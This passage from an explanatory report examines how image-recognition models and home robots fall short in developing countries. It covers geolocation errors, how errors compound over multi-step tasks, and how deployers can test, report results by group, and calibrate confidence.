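All six models made larger distance errors in developing countries, and each difference is statistically significant, but no model's difference in city accuracy is significant. Mukherjee and colleagues single out Gemma 3 27B as an exception because it named cities slightly more accurately in developing countries. That 0.7-point lead could easily be chance, and another breakdown in the same paper shows Gemma naming cities less accurately in developing countries. Its average error was also over 1,000 km larger there.

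A few huge misses can greatly raise an average distance error. GPT-5 Mini was off by roughly 10,000 km on average at 13 Pacific island locations, which make up about 1% of the test but account for about an eighth of the model's total error. The two groups of cities also differ in how well known they are, since the five most visited cities, including New York and Tokyo, are all in developed countries. In a regression that used the logarithm of distance, which limits the effect of huge misses, development status had no clear effect. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the gap largely reflects how well known the sampled cities are.

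The images from developing countries were slightly newer and just as sharp, so picture quality doesn't explain the gap. A shortage of training pictures of little-known cities might explain it, but the study didn't test this. Locating a street is also very different from doing a job there.

### Robots outside rich countries

Tests of robots in homes outside rich countries seem to be rare. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) notes that most reports of robot deployments come from Western and industrialised countries. Its team was based entirely in North America and Europe and had not yet consulted an expert with a Global South perspective.

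General-purpose robots often fail even in the homes where companies test them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a Figure AI test in which the company's robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes new to them. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) points out that robots' skills are often limited to settings like those in their training data, so it would be unwise to expect the same rate in a home with a charcoal stove and no running water.

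### From a wrong label to a wrong action

An agent's label for an object usually determines what it does next. Suppose someone asks a robot to water the plants, and it mistakes a charcoal stove for a flowerpot, as CLIP might. It may then fill a jug, go to the stove and pour water on the coals, all without any error in its movements. Other labeling errors, such as calling a couch a sofa, do no harm.

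Small differences in recognition accuracy can grow over a long task. If a task needs $n$ correct recognitions, each with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is $p^n$. For ten recognitions, that chance is about 60% when each is 95% reliable and 20% when each is 85% reliable, so a 10-point gap in recognition becomes a 40-point gap in finished tasks. Image models' accuracy gaps by income are often larger than 10 points, so the effect could be severe if they carried over to robots.

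Real agents differ from this calculation in several ways. Errors are seldom independent, because one dark kitchen can cause many of them. Failures then cluster in particular homes, and more tasks succeed overall than the formula predicts. Agents can also look again, ask someone or check the result. If an agent notices a share $c$ of its mistakes and gets one fresh attempt at each, the chance of completing the task is

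$$\left(p+(1-p)\,c\,p\right)^n$$

| Mistakes the agent notices | Task success at 95% | Task success at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Half | 77% | 41% |
| All | 98% | 80% |

Checking helps a lot, and it narrows the gap between the two agents if they notice nearly all of their mistakes. The calculation assumes that a second look is as likely to succeed as the first, which is reasonable for a blurred view but optimistic for an object the model has never learned to recognise.

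GeoAgent suggests that current models are often poor at recovering from a bad first guess. When a model eventually named the right city, its first guess had typically been 847 km away, compared with 2,341 km when it failed. More exploration improved guesses that were roughly right but seldom corrected bad ones. When the researchers removed the limit on actions and prompted GPT-5 Mini to reconsider, it took about twice as many actions and its average error rose from 900 km to 1,218 km.

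One version of FarmerChat's planned replacement identifies the crop first, then considers only the diseases known to affect it, typically about ten. If it misidentifies the crop, the right disease may not be on the list. To keep such errors from affecting pest identification too, Ganesh and colleagues did not filter the list of 92 pests by crop, since a caterpillar looks much the same on any plant.

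### What a deployer can do

The first step is to test the system on pictures from the places where people will use it. A general benchmark is a poor substitute, since even GeoDE and Dollar Street can give the same model very different scores. Testing on a hundred pictures, each from a different home, would measure an accuracy of 85% to within about 7 points, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small one.

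Adapting an existing test is cheaper than taking new photographs. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety test, does this partly by rewriting the original questions and using an AI model to add Korean elements to the original pictures. But edited pictures may be easier for models than real ones, as they were in the tests of local norms, so a deployer should include real photographs too.

Deployers should also report results separately for each group of users. FarmerChat named a crop for 52% of all photographs, but the rate was 30% in India and 66% in Ethiopia. They should include rejected pictures and unanswered questions, because a system that rejects hard pictures can look very accurate on the rest. Even results by country may not show how well a system works for poor households, so deployers also need results by income where people are willing to provide it.

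The evidence for letting a model express doubt is more mixed. Some of the blind people whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed thought confidence ratings would help them discard bad answers quickly, while others expected the extra information to slow them down. A model must also express doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right. FarmerChat's fine-tuned model can ask for a close-up of a particular leaf or insect, which is more helpful than a percentage alone. But it asked for another photograph in 57.5% of cases, including 53% of the cases in which it had already named both the crop and the problem correctly. Some of those requests may be sensible before a farmer buys pesticide, but they are a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right.

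A deployer can check this by comparing confidence with accuracy in each group. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time for pictures from rich homes but 70% of the time for pictures from poor ones, a single cut-off will let through three times as many errors for the poor homes. The deployer could then set a stricter cut-off for pictures resembling those from poor homes and send more of them to a person for review.

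Local users can reveal problems that a test's designers never considered, such as the unreadable Korean text and the unrecognised Mexican groceries. Interviews with a few dozen people are enough to find such problems but not to estimate how common they are. The users also need to come from the places concerned. *Touvigation* (2026) interviewed eight blind and low-vision people in Mandarin about using AI assistance indoors, but all were aged 19 to 31. Blind users can't detect many of the errors made by apps that describe pictures to them, so a deployer should also pay sighted people from the same communities to check a sample of the answers, with the users' consent.
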